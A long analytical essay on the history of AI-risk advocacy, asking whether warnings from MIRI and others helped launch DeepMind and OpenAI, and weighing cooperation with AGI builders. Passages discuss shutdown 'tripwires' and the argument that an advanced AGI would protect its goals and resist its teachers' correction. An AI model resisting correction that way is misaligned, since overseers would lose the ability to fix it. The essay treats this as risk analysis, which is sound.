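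Shulman and Armstrong (2011) developed the comparison in an extended abstract. The first five nuclear powers tested their bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, so even the Soviet Union, which had excellent spies, was four years behind the United States. That gap did not let the United States disarm its rivals easily. An intelligence explosion might let the leading state do so, because a rival only months behind at the start could soon be many generations of technology behind. A government that understood this would have a strong incentive to start a Manhattan Project for AI, either to dominate its rivals or to stop them from dominating it.

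Such a race would be dangerous even if nobody used AI as a weapon. An accident could kill everyone, but the benefits of winning would go mostly to the winner, so each state would take more risk than was good for humanity. Shulman and Armstrong described how states might trade safety for speed, for example by using more computing power to run AIs faster or in greater numbers than people could supervise in detail. They also expected the states with the most optimistic or cavalier views of the risk to be most likely to take the lead.

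Their reasoning applies to states that take AI seriously, and a public warning is meant to make people take it seriously. But a state that takes AI seriously also has more reason to want a treaty. Shulman and Armstrong thought states had more to gain from controlling AI than from controlling nuclear weapons, since merely developing a sufficiently advanced AI would endanger everyone. They saw enforcement as the obstacle, because AI research would be much harder to inspect than a nuclear programme, and a country that cheated successfully might become too powerful to punish. So on their account, warning governments makes a race more likely but also gives them better reasons to avoid one, and it is hard to say which effect would be larger.

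Muehlhauser shared the fear, and around the start of 2012 he expected an arms race once governments saw AGI as a feasible goal. A reader of Shulman and Armstrong's abstract asked whether a race between corporations also deserved consideration, which looks like a better question now than it probably did then. His example was IBM's project to simulate a brain.

A May 2011 conversation, published as an edited transcript (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011), raised a more general worry about backfiring. Tallinn compared the Institute's work to defusing a bomb. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, replied that there might be no bomb, or that it might look very different from what they imagined. Perhaps, he said, the actions they associated with defusing it were "the ones most likely to set off the bomb." He was objecting to the vagueness of the idea of Friendly AI rather than to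 publicity in particular, so it would be a mistake to read his remark as a prediction about DeepMind or OpenAI.

These statements show that people around the Institute understood how belief in AGI's importance could start a race, but they had states in mind. The idea that private individuals would believe the warnings and found companies to build AGI more safely than someone else would comes mainly from later events.

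### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (then a research fellow at MIRI), models the argument mathematically. In the model, several teams are trying to build the first AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, and more safety slows a team down. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster.

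The teams also differ in enmity, meaning how much they mind losing. It ranges from 0, where a team is as happy with a rival's safe AI as with its own, to 1, where it regards a rival's victory as no better than a disaster.

When every team knows every other team's capability, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the runner-up divided by their enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If the leader chose more safety than this, the runner-up would be tempted to lower its own safety and overtake. For example, if the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. The runner-up would have to lower its safety to 0.2 to overtake, which would give it a 20 percent chance of a success it values at 1. Letting the leader win gives it a 40 percent chance of a success it values at 0.5. Both options are worth 0.2 to the runner-up, so it has no reason to overtake.

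If a new team joins halfway between these two, the lead falls to 0.1 and the probability of avoiding disaster falls from 40 to 20 percent. If instead the original teams come to trust each other more and enmity falls to 0.25, the probability rises to 80 percent. Publicity can bring in new teams, and it can make them hostile if they hear mainly that the winner will rule the world. It can also reduce hostility by convincing teams that they would all die in the same accident.

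Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found, to their surprise, that the danger grows as teams learn more about each other's capabilities and their own. This is a reason to be cautious about publicizing the progress of particular projects, but it doesn't apply directly to warnings about the danger, because the teams in the model already know how likely a disaster is. Real builders may not know, and those who learn that their project is more dangerous than they thought may slow down. The model leaves out this possibility, which is the main benefit of a public warning, though it includes the main drawback.

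### The Singularity Summit and DeepMind's first large investor

The Institute held its Singularity Summit every year from 2006 until 2012. According to *Conversation among Cade Metz, Michael Vassar, Jessica Taylor*, it sold the name that year to Singularity University, an organization associated with the futurist Ray Kurzweil. Tallinn told Karnofsky that the Summit was valuable for discussing and spreading the Institute's ideas. He thought many AI developers were unaware of the problem of Friendly AI, and said the Institute was the first group to bring it to his attention.

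But the Summit, a conference on the future of AI, also let a builder present his approach to AGI. *Demis Hassabis*, a DeepMind page accompanying an interview with the company's chief executive, links to the talk he gave at the 2010 Summit on using systems neuroscience to build AGI. His audience included possible investors, although the organization that ran the Summit feared careless builders.

Hassabis was then starting DeepMind with Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, and he wanted money from Thiel, who was already supporting the Institute. Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion* (2023) relays the account he gave the New York Times of how he got it. At a party at Thiel's house, apparently connected with the Summit, he talked about chess because he knew Thiel loved it. He argued that the best players understand the different strengths of the bishop and the knight,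 though both pieces have the same nominal value. "I was preparing for that meeting for a year," he said. Thiel agreed to see the founders the next day and later invested about $2.25 million.

That was nine times the $250,000 that Thiel had given the Institute in the year to early 2011. The Institute's network therefore directed far more of this one donor's money to an AGI builder than to the people who wanted to delay AGI.

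The Spectator's *The end is nigh* credits Yudkowsky with a role in introducing DeepMind's founders to their first funder. This is compatible with what Hassabis remembered, since he would still have needed to say something interesting once introduced. Neither account suggests that a warning inspired DeepMind. If Hassabis spent a year preparing, he had the project in mind well before the Summit. Legg had been working on machine intelligence for years and knew the warnings well. He was building AI even though he ranked it as his number one risk for the century in a 2011 LessWrong interview.

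The Institute's influence on the investors is more plausible. In a conversation at Stanford, Hassabis recalled that when he told a few venture capitalists in 2010 that he planned to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else, they were "quite confused" (McDowell, 2026). Thiel, who had been hearing about AGI from the Institute for years, was not. Tallinn, who also invested, had first learned about the problem from the Institute. Their contact with the Institute seems likely to have made them more willing to fund DeepMind, though Thiel's interest in AGI may have come first and led him to support both organizations.

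It is less clear that DeepMind would have failed without them. Neuron Makers, an unsigned history and so a weak source, describes the company as close to unfundable by ordinary standards, but names the Hong Kong investor Li Ka-shing as another early backer. The market also changed in 2012, when a neural network from the University of Toronto won the main image recognition competition by a wide margin and large companies began to compete for researchers who could train such networks. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for more than $500 million. A similar company looking for money in 2013 would probably have found it, so Thiel's investment may have advanced DeepMind by two or three years at most. It would have advanced AGI by less, because other laboratories were working with the same methods.

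### The founding of OpenAI

OpenAI is a much better fit for the fear that warning about AGI attracts people to build it. In August 2014 Elon Musk recommended Bostrom's new book, *Superintelligence*, on Twitter and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In February 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He called *Superintelligence* the best thing he had seen on the subject.

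Three months later, on May 25, Altman sent Musk an email that became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Altman wrote that he had been thinking about whether people could be stopped from developing AI and had concluded "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He asked whether Y Combinator should start a Manhattan Project for AI. In June he proposed a laboratory to create the first general AI, with safety as "a first-class requirement". The founders announced OpenAI that December.

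The email is good evidence because Altman wrote it privately to someone he hoped to recruit, before there was a company to defend. He may still have chosen reasons that he knew would appeal to Musk. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) begins its history of the AI race with Musk's 44th birthday party in July 2015, which Google's chief executive, Larry Page, attended. Musk has said that he and Page fell out over AI, and that Page called him a "speciesist" for preferring humans to machines. This is Musk's account, and he later competed with Google and opposed OpenAI in court. The party did not give Altman the idea, since he had written to Musk nearly two months earlier.

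Ben's Bites' *A deep dive into the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI, and Anthropic* summarizes the New York Times history as a story in which the people most afraid of AI decided that they should build it themselves. This seems broadly right for Altman and Musk, but it omits their beliefs that AGI was inevitable and that the wrong people were ahead. Without those beliefs, fear of AGI would have been a reason to stay away from it. Altman's email resembles Bostrom's exception for responsible countries, with Altman and Musk as the responsible party.

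Google was ahead partly because it had bought DeepMind. If the Institute's network helped DeepMind get started, it contributed to OpenAI in two ways, by spreading the fear and by helping to create the company that Musk and Altman feared. According to Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk, some of the fear also came from DeepMind. Hassabis told Musk about the danger of AI in 2012, and Musk invested $5 million in the company to keep an eye on it.

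Not everyone joined OpenAI because of a warning. Its leading researcher, Ilya Sutskever, had helped build the Toronto network and left a job at Google to join. Without OpenAI, he would presumably have gone on improving neural networks at Google. OpenAI's founding therefore added less to total AI research than the size of its staff suggests. But it certainly added another strong team, founded because its backers distrusted the leading team. In the racing model, a new team and more enmity both reduce safety.

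Altman didn't expect companies to keep control for long. Center on Long-Term Risk's *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* quotes his view that governments would probably have more resources than any private company once they became serious about superhuman machine intelligence. Shulman was also concerned about this. So far, however, companies have built the leading systems, and the warnings most clearly encouraged a race among companies.

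### Altman's remark about Yudkowsky

In February 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had in his opinion "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funding when few people would discuss the subject, and had been "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI. He added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this. *Open AI Dangerous Technology* (2023), a reposted news article, raises the possibility that Altman was trolling.

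Even if he was, his reasons are worth checking separately. Altman is about the best witness to what led him to start OpenAI, and the record from 2015 partly supports him, since it shows that he was worried about superintelligence. It doesn't show how much of that worry came directly from Yudkowsky and how much came through Bostrom, who had drawn on Yudkowsky's work for years. Altman was not involved with DeepMind, but other accounts agree that Yudkowsky helped it.

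Altman's claim that his best-known opponent did more than anyone else to accelerate AGI is much harder to believe. Researchers at Toronto made deep learning work on a large scale, and a team at Google invented the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, in 2017. Altman surely did more to accelerate AGI by raising the money and releasing ChatGPT than a critic who had hoped to prevent such a race. He also stood to gain from the claim, because it would make his opponent's objections look a little foolish. And he meant it partly as praise, because he thought it safer for AGI to arrive early, provided that its abilities then grew slowly.

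### How far the warnings moved AGI

Even without the warnings, an enthusiast like Kurzweil might have drawn in the same investors and founders. His cheerful books about the Singularity sold widely, and Legg has said that reading one of them around 2000 helped convince him that human-level AI was coming. If most builders came to the subject through Kurzweil or science fiction, the Institute would have changed little by staying silent.

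*Conversation among Cade Metz, Michael Vassar, Jessica Taylor* includes a letter to Metz, a journalist who was writing a book about AI. The letter's writer asked why Yudkowsky had such large effects when Kurzweil, whose message looked more like a religion, did not. Metz had been amazed that Yudkowsky set out to create a community of people concerned about AGI and succeeded. Part of the answer is probably that expecting a disaster pushes people to act in a way that expecting a pleasant future to arrive by itself does not. Some of Yudkowsky's readers responded by doing safety research, and a few by trying to build AGI first.

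The main technical advances seem to have owed little to either man. Faster chips came largely from the market for video games, and the Toronto researchers had been working on neural networks since long before the Institute existed. OpenAI's distinctive contribution was to train much larger language models than other people thought worthwhile, and then to release one to the public as ChatGPT. Google had comparable models but had been slower to release them. If OpenAI had never existed, somebody would probably have done these things one to three years later. The warnings are responsible for only part of that speedup, because Altman and Musk might have started an AI company for other reasons. It seems reasonable to estimate that the warnings sped up AI development by a year or so, but this is little more than a guess. The true figure could be larger, because ChatGPT also led investors to fund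 AI earlier, which brought forward the work they paid for.

The warnings also affected safety research. In 2011 Tallinn put the number of safety-conscious research groups in the world at between two and five, depending on how he counted. In January 2015 Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risk, which used it to begin a programme of grants for 37 AI safety research projects. So within a year and a half of recommending Bostrom's book, Musk had paid for much of the first large round of safety grants and helped to found OpenAI. He gave more to OpenAI. Its founders announced commitments of $1 billion, though OpenAI later said it had received less than $45 million from Musk.

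These sums don't show which effect mattered more, because safety research started from almost nothing. With the earlier model's invented figures, bringing AGI forward by two years lowers readiness, the chance of having a safety theory in time, from 0.30 to 0.252. If readiness would have been below 0.252 in a world with no warnings about AGI and hardly anyone working on its safety, the warnings did more good than harm, even if they changed no builder's mind. But if safety research is mostly serial, a larger field helps less and losing two years does more harm.

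Safety research probably depends on warnings more than AGI research does. Once AI is profitable, builders can attract money and talent without any argument about the fate of humanity, but safety researchers still need someone to persuade donors and students that the danger is real. The difference was smaller in 2010, when ordinary investors did not understand DeepMind's plan and a builder also needed backers who already believed in AGI. Many of those believers were in the Institute's audience, so its publicity was most useful to builders in the same years when the Institute thought few others were working in the field.

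### Later judgments

Yudkowsky has mainly blamed the people who chose to race. On a podcast in 2023, he described crying alone late at night after OpenAI's creation. According to *Open AI Dangerous Technology*, he recalled thinking, "So this is what humanity will elect to do." He has also written on Twitter that a spirit of cooperation had been growing until Musk's launch of OpenAI destroyed it and turned the question into who would get AGI. That fits the racing model, in which a leader with a comfortable lead and no bitter rivals can be careful. It does not fully answer Altman, since people can be responsible for starting a race and still have got the idea from someone trying to prevent one.

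Some people who share Yudkowsky's worries are less gloomy about the outcome. They argue that someone was going to build AGI anyway, and that companies whose founders had at least heard of the danger are better than a trading firm or a corporation that had never thought about it. Their argument depends on whether such founders behave differently from others once they are competing.

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers. They argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, and they call for an international agreement to stop it. In the introduction they write that people who wanted to build truly intelligent machines had to dismiss MIRI's early warnings. Altman remembered those warnings as a reason to begin. Both accounts may be accurate, because a founder could believe MIRI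 about the power of AGI but dismiss its view that nobody could yet control it.

The book is a far more prominent warning than any the Institute issued before 2013, but it probably attracts fewer builders. By 2025 every large investor and government had heard that AGI might be possible and enormously valuable, so the book could add little to anyone's motives for building it. Many of them had not accepted its claims that AGI would be lethal and that countries could agree to stop. Shulman and Armstrong's difficulty remains, since a government that believes the book might seek a treaty or might hurry to get ahead of a rival it expects to cheat. Yudkowsky and Soares try to remove the reason for hurrying by insisting that a superintelligence would kill its owners too. A government that believed this would have nothing to gain from winning the race, but the argument would not deter a government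 that believes only that AGI is powerful.

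## Whether staying aloof forfeits influence over builders

A safety theory protects nobody unless the people who build the first AGI use it. This is the main reason to cooperate with builders instead of shunning them. In the earlier model's terms, cooperating trades some readiness for a chance at adoption.

Supporters of cooperation expected builders to go ahead with or without help from safety advocates. The builders would then decide the machine's goals, how it learned and when to switch it on. They would listen more readily to a colleague or an investor than to a stranger who told them to stop. Safety researchers would also need working systems to learn much of what they wanted to know, and the builders would have those systems. If all this is right, an advocate who stays aloof gives up influence over the design and access to the evidence for at most a short delay.

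### Whether builders will go ahead anyway

*Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (*Journal of Evolution and Technology*, 2012) explains why Goertzel and Joel Pitt, a programmer on Goertzel's OpenCog project, did not expect governments to stop AGI research. They considered bans imposed before and after an "AGI Sputnik moment", their term for an achievement that convinces the public and politicians that useful human-level AGI is close.

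Before the Sputnik moment, a ban would have to cover a good deal of ordinary AI, because nobody could say where ordinary AI ends and early AGI begins. A dozen AGI experts had held a workshop to devise tests for this but reached no firm conclusion. A government that went ahead anyway would have to ban hedge funds' trading programs and its own army's planning systems, and perhaps limit the intelligence of video game characters. After the Sputnik moment, the benefits of AGI would be too obvious to give up, and diplomats would negotiate more slowly than researchers worked. Like Shulman and Armstrong, Goertzel and Pitt thought it would be hard to catch a country that cheated. They feared that a leaky ban would be worse than none, since it would leave the field to countries that cared less about ethics. They allowed that governments might have time to agree on controls if progress stalled after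 the Sputnik moment.

Their prediction has held so far. ChatGPT was arguably a Sputnik moment, and no major government has banned work on AGI since its release in 2022. But the prediction is about the whole field, and a particular builder may depend heavily on help. In *what would it take to move rapidly* (2010), Goertzel wrote that his company, Novamente, could still fund a small amount of OpenCog work through its commercial projects. He expected to keep making progress, but fast progress would take a larger team. He added that his answer to what he needed had hardly changed in five years. So Goertzel was right that somebody would go on building AGI, but OpenCog's speed depended a good deal on outside funding.

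### Tallinn's talks with Karnofsky and Amodei

In May 2011, Tallinn told Karnofsky and Amodei that AI developers were often unaware of the danger. In emails with Karnofsky that continued until late June, he added that when developers of narrow AI (AI for particular tasks) did know about it, their knowledge could often be traced to the Institute. He had also quoted Moshe Looks, the lead AGI developer at Google, who had told a conference in Oxford that AI developers "really should listen to what Eliezer Yudkowsky says", however annoying it was to admit that he was right.

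Tallinn therefore expected the Institute's work to make it more likely that safety-aware people would build the first AGI. He also wanted the Institute to give them tools such as "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut an AGI down if its behavior strayed from what its makers expected. He thought such tools were clearly more valuable than awareness. He said the world needed many more safety-conscious research groups, "be they commercial or not". This was a fairly relaxed attitude to AI companies for someone who put the chance of dying in an AGI disaster in double digits, and it is consistent with his decision to invest in DeepMind.

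This is weaker evidence for cooperation than it appears. The Institute had not funded Google's AGI team, yet Looks, Google's lead AGI developer, was recommending Yudkowsky to his colleagues. That suggests outsiders with good arguments can get builders to listen. But Looks may have taken the warnings seriously because he already moved in the same circle. He had invented MOSES, a method by which a computer evolves its own programs, and had worked with Goertzel, who made it a main component of OpenCog. Looks also went on building AGI at Google, so Tallinn had shown only that builders could learn of the danger, not that they changed what they built.

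Karnofsky doubted that the Institute had much to offer builders. He compared designing safety tools for AGI in 2011 to designing Facebook before the Internet, or even the computer, existed. He expected teams of people assisted by narrow AI to quickly redo and improve on the Institute's work before anyone built AGI. He suggested, for example, that an AI specialized in social science might show that a theory of Friendliness would have almost no effect on what AGI's eventual developers did. In that case, an advocate would lose little influence by staying aloof.

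Karnofsky also thought builders would take the most important precaution without being told. He expected the first AGI to work like Google Maps, which calculates and displays a route but does not drive the car. A user would state a goal, and the machine would predict the consequences of many possible actions and report the best plan for a person to carry out or reject. He argued that software had nearly always worked this way because this design was more useful and safer. He would not want to let such a machine rewrite itself beyond recognition, even with a thoroughly checked theory of Friendliness, because he doubted anyone could be confident enough in the theory.

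Tallinn replied that it would be easy to turn an adviser into an agent. A short "master" program could ask the machine for the best next action, carry it out and ask again. If several groups had such machines, each would face enormous pressure to make its machine more powerful and cut the time it spent waiting for a human. He gave Karnofsky's scenario less than a 10 percent chance, because it required the first AGI to be an adviser, to have no harmful side effects and never to help anyone create a different sort of AGI.

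Tallinn was right about the pressure. The chatbots companies released in 2022 and 2023 mostly answered questions, but within about two years the same companies were selling agents that write and run programs on their own. Builders evidently did not keep to Karnofsky's precaution for long, so safety advocates had something to influence.

Amodei doubted that the advocates knew what to say. He thought Google or Facebook might have insights within a few years that would change everyone's opinion of what an intelligent system is, and he suspected that the ideas of Friendly and unfriendly AI would not apply to what happened. Large neural networks did soon change most people's expectations. Someone working inside an AI company would probably have noticed this earlier than someone studying proofs elsewhere, which is a reason to stay close to builders apart from any chance of persuading them.

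### Whether safety research needs a baby AGI

Wang went further than Amodei, since he thought safety depended on educating an AGI and nobody could learn how to do that before building one. In an April 2012 dialogue with Muehlhauser, he called the recommendation to speed up safety research and slow down capability research wrong. He expected people to learn most of what they needed by interacting with "baby AGIs", much as parents learn to raise children. He compared a demand for safe AI to requiring parents to give birth only to babies who will never become criminals.

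Muehlhauser replied that people could work on most of the problems on his list without an AGI. For example, telling a machine to do what humans want requires knowing what humans want, and philosophers could start on that at once. He also asked whether Wang's rule that "higher safety can only be achieved by more research on all related topics" applied everywhere. The virologist Ron Fouchier had recently altered the H5N1 bird flu virus, and Muehlhauser asked whether humanity should vigorously pursue ways of making it even deadlier. Wang did not address the comparison, but answered that nobody yet had the evidence or argument to ask others to slow their research for safety. He added that the Institute was welcome to promote its own research and attract people to it.

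They also disagreed about how long an education would last. Wang expected an AGI's goals to keep changing. Muehlhauser, following Bostrom, expected an advanced AGI to protect its final goals, because an agent is less likely to achieve its current goals if it lets someone change them. If Muehlhauser was right, teachers could correct a baby AGI only until it became clever enough to resist them. That would make contact with early systems more valuable, but also make mistakes with them much more serious.

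One reader of the dialogue said that people are not very good at raising children, who often grow up to be awful. If making an AGI safe is like raising a child, but with a far less certain outcome, the reader argued, that seems a good reason not to try. The reader thought Wang had a powerful argument against paying for safety theory but none against cutting off money for capability research. Another answered that most children grow up to be average people, and that a machine only had to be about that good. A third asked how dangerous an average person would be with superhuman power.

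The first reader is right that Wang's view, if true, would make theoretical safety research useless but would not make AGI research safe. But Wang's view has been a good forecast of where useful safety knowledge would come from. Researchers developed training from human feedback, and most methods for examining the inside of a neural network, by experimenting on real systems rather than by deducing them beforehand from a theory of ideal agents.

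But experimenting on a system doesn't always require helping its builders. OpenCog was open source, so anyone could have studied the code without funding further development. Outside researchers now do a great deal of safety work on models whose makers have published the weights, the numbers that determine a network's behavior. They can't study the newest systems this way, or see how a company trained a model it keeps private. The need for real systems is therefore a much stronger argument for cooperating with builders who keep their work secret than for cooperating with an open project like Goertzel's.

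### *Nine Ways* and the argument for starting early

Goertzel and Pitt thought nobody could guarantee that an AGI would be Friendly. They hoped to make it significantly more likely than not, and most of their nine suggestions are instructions to a designer:

- A machine should be able to hold ethical knowledge in all the ways that people do. It should remember similar past situations, sense what others feel, reason from principles and act well out of habit.
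- Teachers should match their lessons to its stage of development, so that it learns to share before anyone explains justice to it.
- It should have explicit and fairly stable top-level goals, unlike people, who drop their goals, pursue several that conflict and often misunderstand their own.
- It should want to consult people when it changes its own program, so that the early stages of self-improvement happen slowly.

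They would connect the AGI closely to the Internet and its users, help people with opposed views agree on what the AGI should value, and create a community of AGIs that could restrain any member that went wrong. They conceded that the community would be powerless if one member suddenly became much more intelligent than the rest.

None of these suggestions comes with evidence that it would work on a superhuman machine. But they do illustrate why influence over builders might matter. A designer has to make decisions about goals and self-modification early, and by the time an outsider objects, the whole system may depend on those decisions.

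Goertzel and Pitt preferred to do all this in public. They distrusted elites who claimed to know what was best for everyone, and they expected many readers to find flaws that a closed team would miss. They admitted that terrorists might copy the code, and that their preference was an intuition. Openness makes it easier for safety advocates to be heard, since anyone can propose a change to the program. It also makes their success less valuable, because someone who dislikes the change can undo it in their own copy. Goertzel and Pitt describe such a case, in which one team might use OpenCog to build a cautious "AGI Nanny" while a rival team used a separate copy to hurry towards a superintelligence.

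Goertzel and Pitt's last two suggestions concern speed. They wanted AGI software and the theory of AGI ethics to advance together at a measured pace, and thought the best way to achieve this was to develop advanced AGI sooner. Computers and programming tools keep improving, so builders who start early will progress slowly and leave more time to study each stage. If serious work starts late, a careless group with much better tools could rush through all the stages.

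Suppose that better tools double the speed of AGI research every ten years, and that builders who begin in earnest in 2012 will finish in 2032. If they begin in 2022 instead, they will finish early in 2035, only about three years later. The second half of the work, when the systems are most worth studying, takes almost seven years after the early start but about five after the late one. The late start is therefore better for theorists who can work without advanced systems, because it gives them three more years, while the early start is better for researchers who need those systems, because it gives them nearly two more years to study them.

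Goertzel and Pitt's advice is therefore reasonable if Wang was right about baby AGIs, and harmful if Yudkowsky was right that the theory depends on a long chain of mathematical work. They also assumed there was time to spare, writing that AGI was progressing too slowly for practical work to get ahead of ethical theory. A few months later, Muehlhauser told Wang that almost all AGI money was going to capability rather than safety. Both claims could be true in 2012, since AGI was receiving very little money of any kind, but Muehlhauser's is more worrying for the long run. Goertzel and Pitt also had an interest in their conclusion, which was that the world needed more work on projects like theirs.

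### The Singularity Institute pays for OpenCog

The Institute had already tried cooperating with OpenCog itself. In January 2008 it began paying a full-time systems engineer, Gustavo Gama, and a part-time AI developer, Joel Pitt, according to OpenCog's *The Open Cognition Project*. The same page lists the Institute and Novamente as founding sponsors, with the Institute a major contributor of money and Novamente a major contributor of staff and other resources. Novamente also supplied the original software. Tyler Emerson, who then ran the Singularity Institute, announced OpenCog in its *February 2008 Update* as a "long term initiative" to help people collaborate on beneficial AGI.

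The sponsorship brought in further help. According to Google's *OpenCog and GSoC* (2008), Google paid 11 students in the summer of 2008 to work on OpenCog and a related biology project through Summer of Code, its programme for student work on open-source software. Goertzel wrote the post, and the copy on Open Hub, a directory of open-source projects, is signed with his title as the Institute's director of research. That October, 30 people attended an OpenCog developers' meeting in California, some because of interest generated at the Singularity Summit. The students and possible contributors were a considerable gain for a project with two salaried programmers from its sponsor.

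Goertzel and the Institute later gave different accounts of the arrangement. Goertzel recalled in 2010 that he took the title of director of research when the Institute was helping to fund OpenCog, but never directed any research there apart from OpenCog. Other people directed the rest, which he said was fine with him. They had occasionally discussed operating in a more unified way, but never did. He considered all this ordinary for a small organization that was still getting established.

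Someone speaking for the Institute, apparently Yudkowsky, was much more dismissive in online comments. He said that Goertzel had never received a salary from the Institute and had long opposed its ideas. He wrote that Emerson had once thought it would be good to fund a project of Goertzel's, "but that's it". When another participant found this hard to reconcile with Goertzel's title, he replied that he was willing to call the appointment Emerson's mistake.

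He had also given a reason for the arrangement. Some possible donors didn't want to support an organization that wrote no code, so the Institute sponsored OpenCog. Others objected that Yudkowsky had no academic credentials, so it made Goertzel, who had a doctorate, director of research. Neither step changed anything. He thought the Institute had instead gained credibility from its association with famous people such as Thiel and Kurzweil.

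Documents from the time present the Singularity Institute's involvement with OpenCog as much more than one executive's passing idea. Google's *OpenCog sponsored by the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence*, a page for the 2009 Summer of Code, describes OpenCog as the umbrella for all of the Institute's applied research. Lifeboat's *Dr. Ben Goertzel*, a biography on the website of a nonprofit concerned with existential risk, states that he oversaw the direction of the Institute's research division. But these descriptions were meant to impress students and donors, so they probably exaggerated how closely the two organizations worked together. Goertzel's own account supports the Institute on that point, since it describes a much smaller job than his title suggests.

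The two sides broadly agree about who wanted the arrangement. The relationship weakened when Vassar replaced Emerson, as one would expect if Emerson had been its main supporter. It seems likely that Emerson believed in the project, or at least in its value for fundraising, and that Yudkowsky went along without much enthusiasm.

The Institute decided that OpenCog no longer fell within its focus. After some delay, Goertzel gave up the title because he was no longer directing any of the Institute's research. He stayed on as an adviser and said that was going well. In their 2012 article, Goertzel and Pitt wrote that the Institute had helped to found OpenCog but had come to prefer closed approaches to AGI.

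### Whether the money changed OpenCog

OpenCog got programmers, students, publicity and a respectable sponsor from the arrangement. The Institute got something to show donors who wanted to see code and credentials, although according to the account apparently written by Yudkowsky, the arrangement did the Institute no good. Neither side described the money as a way to make OpenCog safer, and there is no sign that the Institute attached conditions, such as a right to review changes to the system's goals.

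Safety had little effect on OpenCog's daily work. OpenCog described its long-term goal as speeding up the development of beneficial AGI, and said this included developing tools and protocols for safety. But none of the eight student projects that Google listed for 2009 was about safety. The students proposed to store OpenCog's memory in a large database, generate English sentences, evolve neural networks, let virtual dogs and humanoids understand simple language, and analyze data about the brain, among other things. Summer students need small, well-defined tasks, which may partly explain the choice of projects. Even so, a student could have recorded when a virtual dog pursued its goals in a way its teacher hadn't intended.

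Goertzel and Pitt provide the best evidence about the design. Four years after the Institute began funding OpenCog, the system's characters in virtual worlds had three motives taken from the psychologist Dietrich Dörner's theory of human action: maintaining their energy, reducing their uncertainty about the world and having the company of others. Goertzel and Pitt acknowledged that they had not chosen these motives specifically to promote friendliness. They were testing how such demands interact, and said that socially responsible ones would have to come later. This was harmless in a video game, but building a machine before working out its values is the order of work that the Institute feared.

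The article does show signs of the Institute's influence. It takes the term "Friendly AI" from Yudkowsky and discusses his proposal for working out what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Goertzel had devised an alternative that would combine the values people actually hold. Pitt, one of the two programmers on the Institute's payroll in 2008, was a coauthor, and his writing about how to make AGI safe may be the most useful result of the grant. But the grant may have made little difference, because Goertzel had been arguing with Yudkowsky for years before it and would probably have written about Friendliness anyway.

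OpenCog is a poor test of whether cooperation can work. In 2008 the Institute had no safety theory for Goertzel to adopt, and Yudkowsky seems never to have seen the arrangement as a way to persuade him. It does show that money and a title don't bring influence automatically. A funder who wants a builder to change his design has to know what change to ask for, and ask while the builder still needs the money.

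The arrangement also suggests that a funder can stop funding a builder and still talk with them. Despite the hostile comments on his blog in 2010, Goertzel remained an adviser and was willing to debate Muehlhauser in 2012, probably because Muehlhauser asked politely and engaged with his arguments.

The forum post *Ben Goertzel on Charity* reports that Goertzel, when asked where he would donate $100,000, said OpenCog could make great use of it. The post concludes that the Institute should cooperate more closely with AGI projects, but a reader replied that this did not follow from what Goertzel had said. The reader was right, because a builder's wish for money is no evidence that he would give a donor any say in return.

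### What a helper risks

OpenCog illustrates the simplest objection to the influence argument, that a helper may get access to a builder without any control. A builder can be friendly, grateful and sincere about safety and still make every important decision himself. But help that brings AGI only slightly closer needs little influence to be worthwhile. With the earlier model's invented figures, help that brings AGI a year closer breaks even if it gives the helper about a 2 percent chance of persuading a builder who would otherwise have ignored the safety theory. If the help brings AGI five years closer, the break-even chance is about 17 percent. The objection is therefore strong against funding a leading project for years, but very weak against an informal conversation with its founder.

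A helper may also come to share the builder's aims. Employees of an AI company earn a salary, make friends and take pride in what the team achieves, which makes it easier to believe the work is going well. Even if nobody changes their mind, the most worried employees are the most likely to resign, so those who remain will on average be more comfortable with the company's plans. An outsider who sees contented safety staff at a laboratory can't tell whether they have influenced the builders, the builders have influenced them, or the unhappy ones have left. The Institute mostly avoided this change. In 2008 it still planned to build an AGI, so it already shared that aim, and it later moved away from Goertzel's approach.

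A respected ally also makes a project look safer to other people. Goertzel's title may have been empty at the Institute, but it was useful to him elsewhere. In 2020, about ten years after he gave it up, he was still introduced on Lex Fridman's podcast as a former director of research at MIRI. A listener might easily assume that the organization most worried about AGI had approved of his methods. The title stayed associated with him long after the funding ended, and the Institute had no practical way to take it back.

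Some people thought builders could do more for safety than any of their allies could. In the comments under the dialogue with Wang, one reader said that, in summary, the builders believed AI was terribly dangerous but the Institute could do nothing about it. Another replied that even if the Institute was irrelevant, AGI researchers could still help by not advancing capability. He thought the researchers would not take this seriously because the habit of endorsing technological progress was too strong.

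That proposal would not reduce readiness at all. A researcher who stops gives safety work more time, though rivals who carry on may take some of it back. But someone still needs enough influence to persuade the researcher to give up the work he trained for, and Goertzel and Wang would not have given up theirs for people who could not yet show them a rigorous argument. The proposal therefore requires far more of builders than Tallinn's tripwires do, and it gives them no reason to trust the person asking.

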